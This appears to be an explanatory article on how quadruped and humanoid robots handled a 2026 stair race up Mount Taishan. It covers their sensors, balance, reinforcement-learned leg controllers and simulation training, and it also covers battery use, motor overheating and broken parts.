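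Rain causes smaller problems too. Drops in the air produce false points close to the sensor, and a film of water darkens stone, which weakens the reflection. Glare can make a stereo camera calculate the wrong distance, because a bright reflection appears in a different place in each lens's view and the camera may match the two spots anyway.

The robot's own movement also distorts its measurements. According to *laser inertial odometry*, a dataset description on IEEE DataPort, laser SLAM can become inaccurate when a quadruped moves and turns quickly. If a lidar takes a tenth of a second to complete a scan while the robot turns at 60° a second, the robot will turn 6° during the scan, enough to shift a point 5 m away by about 52 cm.

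Engineers correct for this with an inertial measurement unit, which records rotation and acceleration many times during each scan. The software uses these readings to correct each point's position. If the correction is accurate to 0.1°, the remaining shift at 5 m is under 1 cm. Blurred camera images are harder to repair. At the same turning speed, an exposure of a hundredth of a second smears the image across about six pixels, and a shaded path needs longer exposures than an open one.

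### The sensors on Cyvet and the A2

Much has been published about Cyvet, UNIUBI AI's small quadruped, but nearly all of it comes from the company. According to Zhang, the robot used lidar during the competition to tell steps from rocks and other obstacles and to build a point-cloud map for navigation. The lidar may have been an addition. In June, 智东西's *全球首例！杭州四足机器人硬核亮相，完成 720°连续后空翻* (2026) listed a stereo camera and an ultra-wideband radio for following a person as standard equipment, and lidar as an optional attachment.

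Wang Tao, UNIUBI's chief technology officer, said in 智东西's *30天闪电进化！对话宇泛智能CTO* (2026) that the company had developed its own visual SLAM, which builds a map from camera images. This is compatible with the use of lidar on the mountain, since many robots combine the two.

Wang also said that one processor on Cyvet's main board interprets the surroundings and plans, while another controls movement within milliseconds. Slow planning therefore need not delay the legs. 凤凰网科技's *宇泛四足机器人“灵猫”亮相WRC2026* (2026) repeats the company's statement that Cyvet can sense and make decisions without a network connection, which would be useful on a mountain with patchy reception.

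UNIUBI calls the larger system Manas. 第一财经's *对话宇泛智能赵弘毅* (2026), an interview with the company's founder, describes it as a multimodal model, an AI that handles several kinds of input, such as images and text. It is unclear how much of the climb Manas controlled and how much relied on ordinary SLAM and route planning.

The company also said that Cyvet followed no preset trajectory, according to 钛媒体's *宇泛“灵猫”完成3.9公里山地全自主通行*. A preset trajectory is a recorded line that the robot repeats. Cyvet could still have had a stored map, across which it chose its own line. It probably did, because the team spent two weeks on the mountain adapting its software to wet steps and passing tourists, and it would have been odd not to keep the scans. UNIUBI told 程 that it had fully verified Cyvet's autonomous navigation and obstacle avoidance, but it did the verification itself.

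Less information is available about the winning A2. 快科技 reported that it scanned the ground in real time with lidar and a depth camera. However, The Robot Report's *Unitree launches A2 quadruped equipped with front and rear lidar* (2025) lists two lidars, an ordinary high-definition camera and a front light, and mentions a separate depth camera only for Unitree's older B2.

The sensors also seem to vary by version. *unitree a2 standard quadruped robot dog*, a page from the reseller RoboStore, lists one lidar and one wide-angle camera for the standard model. *Unitree A2 · Industrial Quadruped*, documentation from the reseller MYBOTSHOP, describes two lidars that together cover all directions. The team may have added a depth camera for the race, or 快科技 may have used the term loosely.

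MYBOTSHOP also lists protection against dust and water, which keeps rain out of the electronics but doesn't reduce reflections from puddles. The second lidar could be more useful on the stairs, because it scans the steps the robot has just climbed and gives the software more surfaces to match. These descriptions don't show whether the winning team had stored a map of the path.

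## Controlling the legs on uneven stone

To keep the robot from falling as it moves to a foothold, the controller has to swing the foot into place, push the body up onto the next step and correct any sway before another foot lands. Researchers have published a good deal about training such controllers, but the teams on Mount Taishan have said little about theirs.

### Why four legs leave more room for error

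A robot standing still keeps its balance if its centre of mass, the average position of all its weight, is above the area enclosed by its feet. On a staircase, a quadruped's weight shifts towards its rear feet because its body tilts with the slope. If the body stays parallel to the stairs, the distance left before the robot tips over backwards is

*m* = (*L*/2) cos *θ* − *h* sin *θ*

Here *L* is the distance between the front and rear feet, *h* is the distance from the centre of mass to the line joining them, and *θ* is the slope of the stairs.

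A quadruped with *L* = 70 cm and *h* = 50 cm has a stability margin of 35 cm on level ground. With a 19 cm step every 60 cm, the average above Hutian Pavilion, the margin is about 18 cm. On a flight with treads 30 cm deep, it is only 3 cm. On slopes above 35°, the robot would fall backwards unless it leaned forward or moved its feet.

A walking quadruped also has less support than a standing one. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller trained for the Swiss robot ANYmal. The controller always trots, so two diagonally opposite feet are on the ground at a time. The area between them is a thin strip, so the robot is often slightly off balance. But at the controller's basic rhythm of 1.25 strides a second, the other pair lands within about 0.4 seconds, and the robot can stop at any point with all four feet down.

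A humanoid has less room to balance, even when it stands still. With both feet side by side on an 18 cm tread, its base of support is at most 18 cm deep. If its centre of mass is 70 cm up, a lean of about 7° is enough to tip it over.

It also falls faster the further it leans. In the simplest model, a weight on top of a stiff leg, a small offset *x*₀ grows to

*x* = *x*₀ cosh(*t* / √(*h*/*g*))

after *t* seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For this humanoid, an offset of 2 cm becomes 4 cm after 0.35 seconds and 14 cm after 0.7 seconds. The robot therefore has to keep catching itself by putting a foot in front of its moving body. To come to rest, it must step about *v*√(*h*/*g*) ahead of its centre of mass, which is 27 cm at a speed *v* of 1 m/s, roughly the pace of the winning humanoid.

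On flat ground the foot can land wherever this formula puts it, but stair treads are at fixed distances. If the treads are 18 cm deep, the middle of the nearest one can be up to 9 cm from the ideal spot, and the robot has to compensate with its ankles, its upper body or its next step. Uneven stairs make this harder because the error changes from one step to the next.

### From sensor readings to motor torque

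Engineers used to write much of a walking controller by hand, with separate rules for lifting a foot, landing it and reacting to a slip. Lee and colleagues argue that such systems become more complicated with every new kind of ground and still fail in situations nobody planned for. Many researchers now use reinforcement learning instead, where a neural network learns by trial and error to maximize a defined reward.

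A recent example is the controller that Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiking in the Wild*, trained for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. Every fiftieth of a second, the network receives:

- the speed and direction that the robot should walk in
- the body's rotation speed and the direction of gravity relative to the body
- the angle and speed of each joint
- the joint angles that the network requested last time.

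These come to 96 numbers. The network receives the last eight sets of them, along with eight depth images of 32 by 18 pixels. It outputs 29 target angles, one for each joint.

A simple formula then turns each target into a torque, the turning force of the motor:

*τ* = *k*ₚ(*a* − *q*) − *k*_d *q̇*

Here *a* is the joint's target angle, *q* is its actual angle and *q̇* is its speed. The first part acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second like a damper that slows it. Suppose *k*ₚ is 100 and *k*_d is 2, in the usual units. A knee that is 0.1 radians (about 6°) short of its target and moving towards it at 1 radian a second gets a torque of 10 − 2 = 8 newton metres.

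By design, the joint often doesn't reach its target angle. A knee supporting a load of 20 newton metres needs a target 0.2 radians beyond its actual position, so the network controls force by setting targets the joint won't reach. This spring-like response also makes the leg somewhat soft. If a foot hits a step it should have cleared, the leg gives a little and the gap between target and actual angle grows, which lets the network detect the collision without a sensor in the foot.

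The torque calculation usually runs much faster than the network. In *Blind Bipedal Stair Traversal via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (Siekmann, Green and colleagues, 2021), the two-legged robot Cassie ran its network 40 times a second and its torque calculation 2,000 times a second, so the motors made 50 corrections for each network decision.

### What the reward contains

The reward tells the network what counts as good walking. Zhu and colleagues added up 27 terms. With the smaller ones left out, the reward at each moment is

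*R* = 2*e*^(−(Δ*v*/0.5)²) + 2*e*^(−(Δ*ω*/0.5)²) + 3 − 0.5*W* − 4*E* − 0.4*S* − 3*T* − 0.005*A*

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Δ*v*, Δ*ω* | Difference between the requested and actual walking speed (m/s) and turning speed (rad/s) |
| 3 | Fixed reward for not having fallen |
| *W* | 1 if the robot dawdles when asked to walk, more if it moves backwards |
| *E* | Overlap of the foot with the edge of a step, multiplied by the foot's speed |
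| *S* | Sliding of a foot that is on the ground |
| *T* | Tilt of the body |
| *A* | Sudden changes in the joint targets |

A robot told to walk straight ahead at 0.5 m/s receives a reward of 7 if it does so perfectly. If it stands still instead, it receives 0.74 + 2 + 3 − 0.5 = 5.24, or three quarters as much. Standing is therefore a good choice for a robot that would probably fall on the stairs, since a fall ends the run and all further reward. Walking brings more reward only after the robot has learned to climb fairly safely.

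The training program maximises the total over time, with later rewards counting for less:

*R*₀ + *γR*₁ + *γ*²*R*₂ + …

With *γ* at 0.99 and 50 decisions a second, a reward one second away still counts for about 60% of its full value, so the network learns to avoid a poor foothold even when the robot doesn't fall until two steps later.

Robots can also exploit loopholes in a reward. When Zhu and colleagues gave their simulated robots random speeds and directions, some turned round in front of an obstacle instead of crossing it. The researchers fixed this by choosing a reachable flat spot and sending the robot towards it. In simulation, the fix raised the robot's success rate on a 40 cm platform from 12% to 100%. Even without the fix, the robot climbed ordinary stairs 95% of the time.

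It is less clear whether stairs need a special reward. Siekmann and colleagues did not use one, and their tests showed that adding stairs to the training terrain was enough, although they had first thought they would need a more complicated reward. They penalised force on a foot that should be in the air and movement of a foot that should be on the ground, which is enough to produce stepping. The rest of the reward was for the right speed, a steady body and smooth movement.

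### Practising on simulated stairs

Training on a real robot would take too long and break too many parts. Siekmann and colleagues trained each controller on 300 million time steps, or about 87 days of walking at 40 time steps a second. A simulator can complete this training much faster, partly because it can run many robots at once. Zhu and colleagues simulated 4,096 humanoids in parallel on a single graphics card.

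Researchers usually start training on easy ground. Lee and colleagues automated the increase in difficulty by repeatedly choosing terrain that the robot could cross in roughly 50% to 90% of attempts, so the steps became higher as it improved. A robot learns little if it always or never falls. Siekmann and colleagues did not need this progression. Their staircases had one to eight steps, and they varied the height and depth of each step by up to 1 cm so that the network couldn't memorise a regular flight.

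The practice stairs were quite different from the worst ones on Mount Taishan:

| | Step height | Tread depth |
|---|---|---|
| Siekmann and colleagues, training | 10 to 21 cm | 24 to 30 cm |
| Zhu and colleagues, training | 5 to 23 cm | 30 cm |
| Mount Taishan | about 19 cm on average | 18 or 19 cm at the narrowest, if Li Zhongzheng meant depth |

The average step height on the mountain is well within both ranges, but the narrowest treads are outside them. A controller trained only on 30 cm treads might still manage an 18 cm one, but it was never trained to choose between letting the foot overhang and turning it sideways. A team preparing for this race would benefit from adding such stairs to its simulator, using its own scans of the path.

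Lee and colleagues found that a network with access only to joint and body sensors learned too slowly on rough ground. They therefore first trained a "teacher" that received the exact shape and slipperiness of the simulated ground. A "student" then learned to copy the teacher's actions using only readings available to a real robot. The student has to infer the ground's shape and slipperiness from its recent movements, so it needs some memory. Siekmann and colleagues likewise found that controllers without memory performed poorly on stairs, even after practising on them.

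### Why researchers vary friction, mass and delay

A simulator is always slightly wrong. A network that has practised with only one value for friction or weight may rely on it and fall over when the real value is different. Researchers therefore change these values at random during training. Siekmann and colleagues used the following ranges:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Ground friction coefficient | 0.5 to 1.1 |
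| Mass of each part | 0.5 to 1.7 times normal |
| Damping in the joints | 0.5 to 3.5 times normal |
| Error in the measured joint angles | up to 0.05 radians either way |
| Decisions per second | 37 to 42 |

With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a foot starts to slide on a slope of about 27°; with 1.1, it starts to slide at about 48°. An error of 0.05 radians at the hip moves the foot of a 60 cm leg by 3 cm. Varying the number of decisions per second imitates irregular delays in the robot's computer. Zhu and colleagues also delayed the camera images by one frame and added noise, blur and missing patches.

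This can prepare a robot for conditions it never met in simulation. Lee and colleagues strapped 10 kg to a robot that had never practised with a load, and it still climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm. The robot also crossed mud and snow, although it had practised on rigid ground.

The extra caution uses more energy. Siekmann and colleagues compared controllers by cost of transport, the energy used divided by the product of the robot's weight and the distance travelled. On simulated flat ground it was 0.46 for the controllers trained on stairs and 0.38 for those trained without them, a difference of about 21%. When they gave the network a signal showing whether stairs were within a metre, the figure on flat ground fell to 0.39. On a path where paving alternates with flights of steps, a robot with even a crude map could therefore save energy on the level stretches.

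### When a step is higher than expected

Some controllers, which researchers call blind, sense the ground only through the joints and the body's motion sensors. Others also receive a height grid or a depth image. Both kinds will sometimes meet a step higher than they were prepared for, but they respond differently.

A blind controller can react to a step only after a foot hits it. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the front feet rose at most about 13 cm during normal walking, so a 16.8 cm step caught them. The controller then lifted the trapped leg higher on its next swing, up to 22.5 cm for the left front foot. It had learned this reflex in training, where robots that freed their feet collected more reward.

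On Mount Taishan, a robot that lifted its feet only 13 cm would hit the average step every time it came to a new flight. One solution is to lift the feet higher all the time. The blind controllers that Siekmann and colleagues trained on stairs did this, and they also brought the foot down more steeply. The foot moved forward only 14 cm while it was low enough to hit the front of a step, so the robot was less likely to stub its toe and trip. The method depends on the foot touching a solid riser, and in simulation, stairs with open backs caused many more falls. The mountain's old stone steps are solid, so this weakness should matter less there.

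A controller with a height map can lift the leg before it touches anything. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, compared one with the earlier blind type on real wooden steps between 12 and 36.5 cm high. They gave each robot ten attempts at each height:

| | Blind controller | Controller with a height map |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Success rate fell at 20 cm | Reliable up to 30.5 cm |
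| Top speed on flat ground | 0.6 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| Top turning speed | 0.6 rad/s | 3 rad/s |
| Course with platforms, stairs and blocks | Got stuck and needed lifting and pushing | Completed without help |

The average step on Mount Taishan is just below the height at which the blind controller began to struggle. Some steps are higher, and a robot of that size would probably have got stuck on them fairly often. *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022) explains that the speed doubled on flat ground because a robot with a map can confirm that the ground is flat, while a blind one has to walk as if it might not be.

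The map can be wrong, though, and a robot that trusts it completely may step into a hole. Miki and colleagues dealt with this by adding a weight *α* between 0 and 1 to the information from the map:

estimate of the ground = what the body sensors suggest + *α* × what the map suggests

The network learned to set *α* itself because 30% of the practice runs had a badly shifted map and another 10% had a map too noisy to use.

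The researchers then tried to fool the real robot. It prepared to step onto a block of foam that looked solid, sank in, and lowered its estimate of the ground's height. It walked into a transparent plastic block as if the floor were flat, felt the collision, and raised its estimate. When the researchers covered the sensors completely, the robot bumped into the first stair and then climbed the rest. On the way down, it landed hard on its front feet but did not fall.

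If a step is 4 cm higher than the map shows, a good controller that uses the map reacts much as a blind one would. The foot hits the edge, and the controller corrects its estimate and lifts the foot again. The robot loses some time and balance, but only on steps where the map is wrong. The same mistake is more dangerous for a humanoid, because it has only one other foot to stand on while it tries again.

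### From a staircase to a mountain

The most relevant of these tests for Mount Taishan is Miki and colleagues' hike on the Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland. Their ANYmal walked a 2.2 km loop with 120 m of climbing and slopes of up to 38%, over wet rock, high steps and tree roots. It reached the summit in 31 minutes, four minutes faster than the signposted time for human hikers, and finished the loop in 78 minutes. It didn't fall, and the team stopped it only to reattach a shoe and change batteries.

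The course in Shandong was harder in some ways, with nearly 600 m of climbing, but the winning quadruped was much quicker. It gained about 14 m of height a minute, compared with about 4 m on the way up the Etzel. Some of the extra speed must come from stronger motors and some from better control, but the times alone aren't enough to work out how much each contributed.

An earlier ANYmal, using the blind controller from Lee and colleagues, went down stairs about as steep as the narrowest on Mount Taishan during an underground search competition organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The steps were 18 cm high and the slope was about 45°, which implies treads about 18 cm deep. The robots completed four one-hour missions without the controller failing. Climbing such stairs is a different task from descending them, but the feet have equally little room.

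There is less evidence for two-legged robots. Siekmann and colleagues tested Cassie on an outdoor staircase, where it completed eight of ten climbs and all ten descents without a camera or map. This was impressive in 2021, when most two-legged robots needed accurate vision or a carefully prepared laboratory to use stairs. In simulation, the controllers did worse when the robot approached too slowly or too fast. At low speed, it probably lacked the momentum to get past a badly placed foot.

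A success rate of 80% per staircase is far too low for a mountain. At that rate, a robot would have an 11% chance of climbing ten staircases in a row without a fall. To have an even chance of climbing the 600 steps of the official humanoid segment without a fall, it would need to average no more than about one fall in 870 steps. For the full 3,100 steps, the limit is about one in 4,500. Ten trials on a staircase can't establish a rate that low, even if all ten succeed.

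### Humanoids with cameras

Zhu and colleagues' network takes depth images directly from the camera in the G1 humanoid's head, without building a map. They argue that lidar maps depend on an accurate estimate of the robot's position and become distorted when it moves fast. Miki and colleagues had chosen a height map because it let them swap a lidar for a stereo camera without retraining.

In simulation, Zhu and colleagues tested 1,000 robots with each version of the controller. The stairs had 20 cm steps, and the small boxes were isolated blocks 25 to 35 cm high and 30 to 50 cm across:

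| Version | Success on stairs, upwards | Average time on stairs | Success on small boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full controller, camera at 60 images a second | 100% | 5.4 s | 99% |
| Height map, updated 10 times a second | 100% | 5.6 s | 15% |
| No camera or map | 95% | 7.1 s | 3% |
| Camera, but only the latest image | 100% | 6.5 s | 2% |

The versions perform similarly on regular stairs but differ more on small footholds. The last row suggests that the network needs earlier images to cover the camera's blind spot near the feet. The comparison puts height maps at a slight disadvantage, because the map was also updated less often. Zhu and colleagues used the update rate that Wang and colleagues considered realistic in *BeamDojo*, a 2025 paper about humanoids on sparse footholds.

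Their most useful experiment for old stone steps concerns the edge penalty, *E* in the reward above. A network that tries to save energy tends to take short steps and put its feet on the nearest edge. In a simulator that usually works, but a real foot may slip off. They therefore trained one controller with the penalty and one without it, and gave each ten attempts per obstacle with the real G1:

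| Obstacle | With edge penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs, upwards | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Stairs, downwards | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Deep gap | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In simulation, both controllers had succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on all three tests, so a team that tested only in simulation would have seen no reason to add the penalty. The climbing result alone is weak evidence, since two equally good controllers would produce a difference at least that large in the same direction about a quarter of the time. The results for the descents and the gap make a real effect much more likely.

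The penalty trains the robot to place its whole foot on the stone. This would probably help on Mount Taishan, but not where the tread is shorter than the foot.

The headline speed of this work, 2.5 m/s, came from a separate running controller that had not trained on stairs. The final version of the stair controller trained at about 0.5 m/s, half the average pace of the winning humanoid on Mount Taishan. The G1 had to stop and stand before changing controllers, which would be a nuisance on a path that switches between paving and steps. The longest continuous test lasted four minutes.

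Throughout these tests, a person steered the G1 by remote control while the network controlled its leg movements. This division is common, so a robot on the mountain could place every foot by itself and still be unable to navigate on its own.

### What the teams changed on the mountain

Less is known about the controllers in the race. 央视新闻 reported that competing robots sensed the force of each landing through their joints and adjusted the length of their steps, as blind and sighted controllers in the research literature do. Lingsi credits its D50 quadruped's results partly to an in-house motion-control algorithm called SVIP, according to 中山网's *3100多级台阶硬核闯关！中山产机器人泰山登顶夺一金二铜* (2026), but the article doesn't explain how it works. Most of the teams probably used some form of reinforcement learning, though this is an inference from how common it has become in research. That probably includes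 the team that ran a modified G1, but there is no sign that it used the code Zhu and colleagues published.

Zhang described some robots as careful and precise and others as quick and springy, and saw robots pause before moving on.

Beijing Lingyi, the Unitree subsidiary, changed its software on site so that its quadrupeds walked lower than usual. Chen Xiyun, who led the team, told CCTV News that the lower centre of gravity helped the robots get up steep stretches. This is consistent with the balance formula. If the quadruped in the earlier example lowers its centre of mass from 50 to 40 cm, its margin on a flight with 30 cm treads grows from 3 to 8 cm, and the slope at which it tips over backwards rises from 35° to 41°.

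Crouching requires more torque at the knees. For a leg made of two 30 cm parts, with the hip directly above the foot, lowering the hip from 50 to 40 cm increases the torque at the knee by 35%. The heat produced in the motor's windings grows with the square of the torque, so it would rise by about 80%. That is a considerable increase for a climb on which some motors overheated. Chen was mainly preparing for the cargo race when he described the change, and the team may have used a different posture for the A2 that won the speed race.

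Shandong University's team fitted its robot with shoes because it expected wet and slippery ground. A softer or rougher sole can raise friction, but it also adds weight at the end of the leg, where weight loads the motors most, and may make the foot larger. If a shoe widens the contact area from 5 to 7 cm, the allowable placement error on an 18 cm tread shrinks from 6.5 to 5.5 cm. A controller trained with varied friction and mass should work with a light shoe without retraining. The hike on the Etzel showed that the shoe also has to stay on.

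The same team raised its robot's speed on flat ground from about 0.8 to 1.1 m/s, which would save 5 minutes 41 seconds over a kilometre of level paving. Li Zhongzheng, the student who had measured the narrow stretch, said they would try the new version on the path and return to the previous day's version if the new one did worse. Keeping the old version available was sensible because a robot that walks faster on the flat can reach the first step too fast or with its feet in the wrong place.

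Wang Jian, an engineer with a team from Shenzhen, said its robots had practised on hills near home without much trouble but had more difficulty on Mount Taishan. The practice ground had been too easy, which is also a problem for controllers trained in a simulator. Even teams with good controllers therefore benefited from the test runs before the race, which let them find the difficult steps while there was still time to change the software.

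## Battery use, overheating and broken parts

Unlike a short staircase, thousands of steps test whether a robot can keep climbing once its motors are hot, its battery is low and each foot has struck stone a few thousand times. An unnamed expert at the China Center for Information Industry Development told Science and Technology Daily that the competition tested whether humanoids could turn short bursts of athletic ability into sustained work.

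Heat builds up slowly, so a brief test can miss it completely. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, studied the motors of the Go2, a small Unitree quadruped. They calculated that an extra 10 W of heat in one motor warms it by only about half a degree in 20 seconds, but by roughly 20 °C in the long run. A simple curve fits both figures:

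Δ*T* = 2*P*(1 − e^(−*t*/14))

Here Δ*T* is the rise in temperature in °C, *P* is the extra heat in watts and *t* is the time in minutes. With 20 W of extra heat, the motor would be 1 °C warmer after a 20-second stair climb, 20 °C warmer after ten minutes and 38 °C warmer after 41 minutes 41 seconds.

Wear also accumulates with each step. A robot that puts every foot on every step loads each foot 25 times on a 25-step staircase and more than 3,100 times on the full course, so a screw or sole that easily survives the staircase can fail during the full climb.

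### The energy needed to climb 600 m

The least energy that can lift a robot is its mass times gravity times the height gained. For a 40 kg robot climbing 600 m, this is

40 × 9.81 × 600 = 235,000 J

or about 65 Wh. Over 41 minutes 41 seconds, it averages 94 W. That is the moving time of the winning A2 according to 胡 (2026), in *宇树机器狗“登泰山”斩获1金2银，官方未派出人形机器人参赛*.

The A2 is slightly lighter, at 37 kg. *Unitree A2*, from heise online, confirms that this includes both batteries. Lifting it therefore takes 218 kJ, or 60 Wh, at an average of 87 W. Unitree says each battery holds 453.6 Wh, so the lift uses less than 7% of the 907.2 Wh in a full pair.

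The robot also uses energy to walk. According to Abhishek, in *Unitree's A2*, it can walk for up to five hours and 20 km without a load, or for three hours and 12.5 km with 25 kg. If each walk empties both batteries, the averages are:

| | No load | 25 kg load |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 181 W | 302 W |
| Energy per kilometre | 45 Wh | 73 Wh |

At 45 Wh per kilometre, 3.9 km of level ground takes about 177 Wh. Lifting the robot takes another 60 Wh, plus the energy the motors waste. If half of the extra electricity goes into lifting the robot, the climb adds about 121 Wh, for a total of about 300 Wh, or a third of the two batteries' combined capacity. The total would be about 260 Wh at 70% efficiency and about 330 Wh at 40%.

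This estimate is rough, partly because the A2 climbed at about 1.5 m/s and the range figures are for 1.1 m/s. But it suggests that the winner had plenty of battery capacity, since even the highest of these totals is less than one battery holds.

### Where the rest of the energy goes

If the A2 used 300 Wh, only 60 Wh remained as height at Zhongtianmen. The other 240 Wh, or 80%, became heat.

Some of the battery's energy did not go into moving the legs. Ségas and colleagues found that a Go2 resting with slack legs drew 44 W, about half of it for the twelve motor units and the rest for the electronics in the body. The A2 is larger and has more sensors, so it could well draw more power at rest.

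Walking loses energy in several other ways. The motors have to speed up each leg and slow it down again, the gears rub, and the foot loses kinetic energy at every landing. Current in the motor windings produces heat even when the joint is not moving. For example, a motor holding a knee at a fixed angle does no mechanical work but draws current the whole time.

How a robot walks can affect its power use as much as what it carries. With a 5 kg load at 1 m/s, the Go2 drew 244 W with an ordinary trained controller and 142 W with one that limited motor heat.

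### Why twice the torque produces four times the heat

A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, while the heat in its windings is proportional to the square of the current. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, describe the temperature of a single motor with the equation

*C* × d*T*/d*t* = *I*²*R* − (*T* − *T*₀)/*Θ*

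The left side is the motor's heat capacity *C* times the rate at which its temperature *T* rises. *I*²*R* is the heat produced by a current *I* in windings with electrical resistance *R*. The last term is the heat that escapes into air at temperature *T*₀, and *Θ* measures how strongly the motor's surroundings resist this heat flow. The temperature stops rising when heat escapes as fast as the current produces it.

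The measurements by Ségas and colleagues put numbers on this for the Go2. These are the heat outputs with the windings at 25 °C:

| Torque at the joint | Heat in a thigh motor | Heat in a knee motor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 N·m | 12 W | 3 W |
| 10 N·m | 49 W | 13 W |
| 20 N·m | 198 W | 54 W |

The knee motor runs cooler because it has an additional gear with a ratio of 1.917. For the same torque at the knee, the motor needs to supply only about half as much torque and produces just over a quarter of the heat, but it has to turn almost twice as fast for the same leg movement.

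Copper's electrical resistance also rises as it warms. A motor producing the same torque generates 24% more heat at 86 °C than at 25 °C, so a hot motor heats up faster than a cold one under the same load, at least until the extra heat it loses to the air offsets the difference.

Motors produce more heat in total when they share a load unevenly. Two thigh motors that supply 10 N·m each produce 49 W of heat apiece. If one supplies 15 N·m and the other 5 N·m, the total torque is unchanged, but the first motor produces 111 W. Overheating therefore often affects one or two joints while the others stay fairly cool.

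Stairs make high torques hard to avoid. The expert who spoke to Science and Technology Daily said that heat builds up most easily when joints turn slowly under a heavy load and keep adjusting the robot's posture. The expert also said that compact joints make a robot agile, but longer climbs require better cooling and more battery capacity, which add size and weight.

### What happens when a motor reaches its limit

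The Go2 shuts down when any one of its motors reaches about 86 °C, even if the other eleven are cool. This only ends the walk on level ground, but on a staircase, a leg that loses power can make the robot fall down the steps.

*Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (Wan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a motor overheating in an outdoor test. A Unitree A1, an older small quadruped, set out with a 3 kg load on a 650 m route with slopes, cobblestones and stairs. After about five minutes, less than halfway along the route, one front knee motor passed its temperature limit and could no longer supply enough torque for walking.

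It is better for a robot to respond to heat before it reaches its limit. Zhang Weimin of Beijing Institute of Technology told Science and Technology Daily that a working robot should slow down, change its gait or replan its route by itself as its joints heat up. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, also suggested rest.

Motors cool slowly at rest, though. In the simple model above, a motor in 15 °C air takes more than six minutes to cool from 86 to 60 °C, even if it produces no heat. The real wait would probably be longer, because the robot's warm body slows the cooling and a stationary robot loses the breeze from its own movement. At 1 m/s, that breeze makes a Go2's front thigh and knee motors lose about 50% more heat directly to the air.

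### The G1 that left on a stretcher

The best-known failure involved a humanoid that Yongda Zhicheng had built on a developer version of Unitree's G1. It overheated partway through the race, and its operator withdrew it for safety, 凤凰网科技 reported. Staff then carried it down on a stretcher. The operator said the same model had performed at China's televised Spring Festival gala, which helps explain why the story spread so widely.

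An empty battery probably wasn't the cause. Unitree (2026) lists a running time of about two hours for a 35 kg humanoid of the G1's size, and the winning humanoid finished the official segment in 27 minutes 26 seconds. The expert quoted by Science and Technology Daily ruled out hot weather as the main cause and said the robot produced heat faster than it could get rid of it. The G1 has local air cooling, which moves air over selected parts. The A2 has it too, so this type of cooling can be enough for the climb on a different robot.

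Raising 35 kg up 600 steps of 19 cm takes only about 11 Wh, or an average of 24 W at the winner's pace, so supporting the body on bent knees is a much more likely source of heat. A walking humanoid often has its whole weight on one leg, while a trotting quadruped spreads its weight over two. If both robots had the same weight, motors and leg geometry, each supporting knee of the quadruped would need half the torque and produce a quarter of the heat.

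Unitree mainly replied that the G1 was not its own entry. InternetUA's *Випробування для техніки. Робот Unitree G1 перегрівся під час сходження на гору* (2026), a second-hand account, adds that Unitree suggested the robot might have been entered without proper tuning. The company did not name the part that overheated.

Unitree has an interest in blaming the set-up, but its explanation is plausible. In the test by Ségas and colleagues, changing only the controller extended the loaded Go2's walk from 19 minutes to 174. A G1 with an ordinary controller could have managed a short performance and still overheated on the mountain. Temperature and current records from each joint would settle whether the set-up was to blame.

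### Two restarts in the cargo race

GENISOM AI's cargo quadruped also overheated, but it finished. Li Jinxiang, the company's marketing manager, told 张, 滕 and 邵 that the robot restarted twice on the way up because its motors were too hot.

The load made overheating more likely. Jimu News reported that several robots carried two watermelons and two trays of eggs, weighing 13 kg in total. That adds about a third to the weight of a 40 kg robot. If the torques rise in proportion, the motors produce about 76% more heat. With a load equal to its own weight, a robot would need twice the torque and produce four times the heat.

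The cargo race also lasted much longer. The winner took 1 hour 51 minutes 29 seconds, long enough for motors to approach their final temperature. A restart can clear the error that stopped the robot, but it does not cool the windings. Unless the team also waits, sprays the motors or slows the robot down, the same joint may soon overheat again.

### Broken screws and worn feet

Zhang Guoteng of Shandong University told CCTV News that the screws in a humanoid robot's foot snapped while the robot was running and climbing on the mountain path. He had never seen this happen in the laboratory.

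The likely cause is metal fatigue, in which repeated loads grow a small crack until the screw breaks, even if none could break it on its own. Narrow steps may have made each load larger. A 35 kg humanoid that puts its full weight on the front of its foot, 10 cm ahead of the ankle, produces a bending load of about 34 N·m. If the front and rear screws are 4 cm apart, the rear ones have to resist a pull of about 860 N, equal to the weight of an 88 kg person. A hard landing would increase the pull.

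A team can replace a broken screw on the path, but the others have been through the same landings and may also be close to breaking, so changing the whole set makes more sense. For the next race, larger screws or a softer sole would reduce the stress, though both add weight to the foot.

煦烽科技C位 reports that GENISOM AI's tests before the race repeatedly damaged a robot part called 脚链, which literally means "foot chain" and may refer to the linkage that moves the ankle. On race day, 凤凰网 photographed a team replacing worn foot parts beside the path. A worn sole has less grip and cushioning, so the robot may slip or land harder before anyone notices the damage.

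Broken parts are often hard to distinguish from control errors. ChinaTechNews' *Robots race up China's sacred Mount Tai carrying eggs and watermelons* (2026) describes a humanoid in a bandana that collapsed on the cobbles before engineers rushed in to repair it. A part may have failed before the fall or been damaged by it. At Doumu Palace, the mountain's porters carried down humanoids that had finished or were in poor condition, according to 闪电新闻.

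### Batteries that drained faster than expected

Zhang Guoteng also said that battery use was far higher than his team had expected, which he blamed on the mountain's terrain and temperature.

The terrain could explain much of it. A team that relied on the A2's advertised range would expect to use about 20% of its batteries over 3.9 km. The estimate above, which includes the climb, is about 33%, or nearly 70% more. Slips, pauses and repeated attempts would add to this.

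Lithium batteries deliver less energy in the cold, so cool mountain air can shorten a run even as it helps keep the motors from overheating. Teams can limit the loss by keeping spare batteries warm until they need them.

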